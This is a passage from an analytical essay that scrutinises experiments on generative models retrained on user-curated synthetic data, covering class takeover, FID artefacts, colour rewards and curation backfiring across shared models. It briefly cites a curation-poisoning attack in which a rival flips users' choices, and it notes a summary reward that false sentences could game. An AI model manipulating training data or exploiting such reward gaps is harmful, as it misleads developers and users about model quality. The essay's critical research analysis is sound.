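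With a limit of 2, a class that starts at 10% can reach at most 20%, 40% and 80% in the first three rounds, so it cannot take over completely before the fourth. This would explain a delay of a few rounds in the flow-model run of Wei and colleagues, but not a much longer one. In Wei and Zhang's one-round result, the mean reward would have risen from 5.5 to 8 if their reward model had kept exactly the top five classes. It rose to 6.36, so the limit did not prevent a larger increase.

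The fraction of images kept also affects variety within a class. Suppose users always pick the images with the highest airplane probability, each at most once. If 10% of the images are airplanes and users keep half of all images, they keep every airplane, so selection doesn't reduce variety among airplanes until they make up more than half of the output. If users keep only one image in twenty, they reject half of the airplanes in the first round. An experiment with the stricter selection would find that airplanes come to dominate the output faster and lose variety earlier, even though the users' tastes were the same.

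### When the judge is also the reward

Several of these experiments use the same classifier to reward images and to count the classes in the output. A small classifier error can then grow over many rounds without showing up in the count. Suppose 10% of a model's images show airplanes, to which the classifier assigns an airplane probability of 0.98, and 1% show birds, to which it assigns 0.999. With γ = 5 and a very large K, birds make up 21% of the output after ten rounds and 92% after fifty. In both cases, the classifier would count nearly 100% of the images as airplanes.

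This circularity is harmless when researchers only want to know whether the average reward rises, as the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues predicts, because the reward is then the right thing to measure. It becomes a problem when they describe the same number as a share of airplanes or as alignment with users. For example, the images that Maerten and colleagues optimised for HPSv3 would count as an improvement by score alone, but people liked them less than the originals.

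FID compares generated images with real ones and doesn't use the reward, which seems to make it more independent. Missing classes alone can still make it worse, as Ferbach and colleagues noted of their airplane experiment, because its object-recognition features depend heavily on what a picture shows. Even 5,000 perfect airplane photographs would get a poor FID when compared with all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

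A simplified network shows how much of the FID can come from class shares alone. Suppose its only features are ten switches, one for each class, and exactly one is on for each image. If the real data has ten equally common classes and the generated data has k of them, also equally common, the FID formula reduces to

FID = 1.8 − 2(k − 1)/√(10k)

It is 1.8 for one class and 0 for ten. The next table rescales these values so that the value for one class is 100, and lists them beside the published results for one to five simulated groups, each favouring a different class.

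| Number of classes or groups | FID from class shares alone, rescaled | FID in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 75 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 59 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 47 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 37 | 35.9 |

The close match is partly luck, because the generated sets also contained other classes and the real network's features encode much more than the class. Still, the calculation shows that FID could improve by this much without any single image getting better. The paper describes the lower FID as a gain in both quality and diversity. Researchers could separate the two by calculating FID within each class, for example comparing generated airplanes only with real airplanes, and by having people judge the images.

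The choice of test inputs can matter as much as the choice of reward. In a text experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, researchers trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, entirely on each other's data. One was meant to summarise news articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Neither model's reward changed much on its own task. But when the researchers gave each model the other's kind of text and scored the output with the model's own reward, the scores improved. Testing only the intended tasks would have suggested that sharing data had little effect.

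These rule-based rewards also had gaps. The summary reward gave higher scores to outputs of about 12 tokens that included frequent words from the article and copied few long phrases, so a false sentence that used the right words could score very well.

### A reward that turns pictures into blocks of colour

The image experiment in the same paper also trains two models on shared data. Users of the first prefer warm colours and users of the second prefer cool ones. For each pixel, the computer calculates the hue, which is a position on the colour wheel, and the saturation, which is how vivid the colour is from 0 to 1. The warm score is

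Warm(x) = the average over pixels of [1 if the hue is warm, otherwise 0] · saturation^1.5

Warm hues run from red through orange to yellow, and cool ones from cyan to blue. The first model's reward is then

r(x) = 3 · Warm(x) + 0.3 · R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for departing from the average colour and contrast of CIFAR-10 images. The second model's reward replaces Warm(x) with the cool score.

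If half of a photograph's pixels are warm with a saturation of 0.3 and the rest are not warm, the colour term gives the photograph 0.25. It gives a plain red square 3. The penalty lowers the square's score by less than 1, so the square still scores much higher than the photograph. Nothing in the formula would make users want to see an object.

In several settings, the models produced increasingly blurry images of nearly one colour, and the objects in them became unrecognisable. The researchers attribute this directly to their reward, which they designed to create a strong conflict. They describe the experiments as "stress tests and existence proofs" and rightly do not present these results as a forecast.

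The experiment could not have produced an airplane takeover, however, because its models generate images for a given class label and users choose between candidates with the same label. The labels for each round come from the previous round's training data, so users' choices do not directly affect the number of airplanes. Ferbach and colleagues' model lost classes because its users chose between them, whereas the models here lost the objects while keeping the labels.

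The choice of reward also determines which outcomes count as failures. When each model took most of its curated images from the other (70% for the warm model and 80% for the cool one), the opposing preferences largely cancelled out. The images stayed closer in colour to real photographs, and both models had low rewards. A researcher interested in natural-looking pictures would probably prefer this outcome to the red and blue squares, but it was among the worst by the paper's measure of alignment.

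### Does the backfire depend on the colour reward?

The main finding is about the effect of giving one model more curated data. Each model started with 8,000 training images, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's set, which raised its curated share to 60%. They trained the models for 54 rounds, by which time both had settled.

Extra curation made the warm model's output warmer, as intended, when at most 30% of that model's curated images came from the cool model. In one setting with a larger share, it made the warm model's output less warm but improved the cool model's alignment. With the strongest sharing in both directions, extra curation made little difference to either model.

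A simple example with classes shows that such a reversal doesn't require a colour reward. Suppose users of model A want airplanes, users of model B want frogs, and both groups always pick their favourite. The real data contains equal numbers of each. If 70% of A's curated images come from B and were picked by B's users, only 30% of A's curated images are airplanes. When A's training data is half real and half curated, 40% of the images it generates are airplanes. If the curated share rises to 60%, that falls to 38%. It is unsurprising that A's users are worse off, because most of the added curation comes from people with the opposite taste.

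The paper also describes a less obvious way for curation to backfire, in which the curated data pushes in the right direction but the interaction between models reverses its effect. In its example, one model writes captions and another makes images, and each trains on the other's output. With the published numbers, however, one pass through both models multiplies some deviations by −1.64, so they keep growing and the loop does not converge, as the theorem on long-run alignment requires it to.

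Weaker feedback gives a loop that does converge and still backfires. Suppose we measure captions by clarity and length, both starting at 0, and users care only about clarity. In each round, curators push clarity up by 1 and length down by 1. The image model feeds back part of the previous round's captions:

next clarity = 1 − 0.37 · clarity + 0.39 · length

next length = −1 + 0.39 · clarity + 0.67 · length

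| Round | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −0.04 | −2.76 |
| Long run | −0.20 | −3.27 |

Curation makes the captions clearer at first, but it also makes them shorter. Through the image model, these shorter captions lead to even shorter and less clear ones later. After eight rounds, users are worse off than they would have been without curation. Without the image model, clarity would have stayed at 1. This example doesn't depend on hue or a classifier, so curation can backfire without either.

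The researchers ran a similar numerical test with 24 traits and no images. When the two models interacted strongly, more curation for the first model improved its own alignment but reduced the second's. So the published evidence that curation can hurt another model's users extends beyond the colour reward. The evidence that it can hurt a model's own users comes from one image setting and from examples like the one above. How often either happens on real platforms depends on how much data models share and how strongly their users disagree, which neither experiment measured.

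### The case for artificial rewards

Artificial rewards are still a reasonable choice, because a known reward makes it easier to work out why a result falls short of the theory, as in the sentiment experiments. With real users, the result might also fall short because they got tired, changed their minds or never followed the choice rule.

Saving time is another good reason to use simulated users. In one run of the CIFAR-10 experiment, they made 50,000 picks over twenty rounds. People would need about 139 hours to make that many at ten seconds each. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment with exactly the same simulated users, which they couldn't do with a human panel.

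Any bounded reward can illustrate a theorem that holds for all bounded rewards. A counterexample can also use any reward. One valid case where more curation fails to improve alignment disproves the claim that it always does, even if the users in that case wanted red squares. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* makes this argument, which is correct.

But a result that holds for every reward is often uninformative about any particular one. Wei and colleagues prove that, with fixed tastes, each round reduces the odds of a lower-reward item relative to a higher-reward one by at least a certain factor. For pairs, τ = 5 and a reward gap of 1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0045% per round, so halving the odds could take about 15,000 rounds. In the idealised airplane case, which has the same gap, airplanes pass 99% of the output in six rounds. Predicting the speed requires knowing the specific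 reward and the starting mix.

Some published conclusions are broader than this defence supports. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that a growing share of curated synthetic data on the web "automatically optimizes preferences for future trained large models". Their theorem covers one model that trains on its own outputs, selected by users with one fixed reward. But the web contains outputs from many models, picked by people who disagree, and the later work on shared data shows that alignment can fall under those conditions.

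Wei and Zhang argue that their attack is practical because a rival company could learn users' tastes from its own customers. In their experiment, those customers and the target's users all share one ranking. Real customers would disagree with each other, which would make it harder to know which choices to flip.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* suggests that even mild differences in political framing between news outlets could affect which narratives survive when the outlets' AI tools reuse each other's text. This may be true, but the paper's image experiment used opposite preferences and a reward that did not depend on content, so it provides no evidence about mild differences in framing.

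*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* makes the boldest claim, calling a mixture of preferences "a theoretically sound alternative to human oversight" where human data is scarce. Its theorem shows that two conflicting rewards can both continue to influence a model's output, but not that the rewards are worth keeping or correctly weighted. The researchers chose the rewards and weights in the experiments, and someone would still have to choose them on a real platform.
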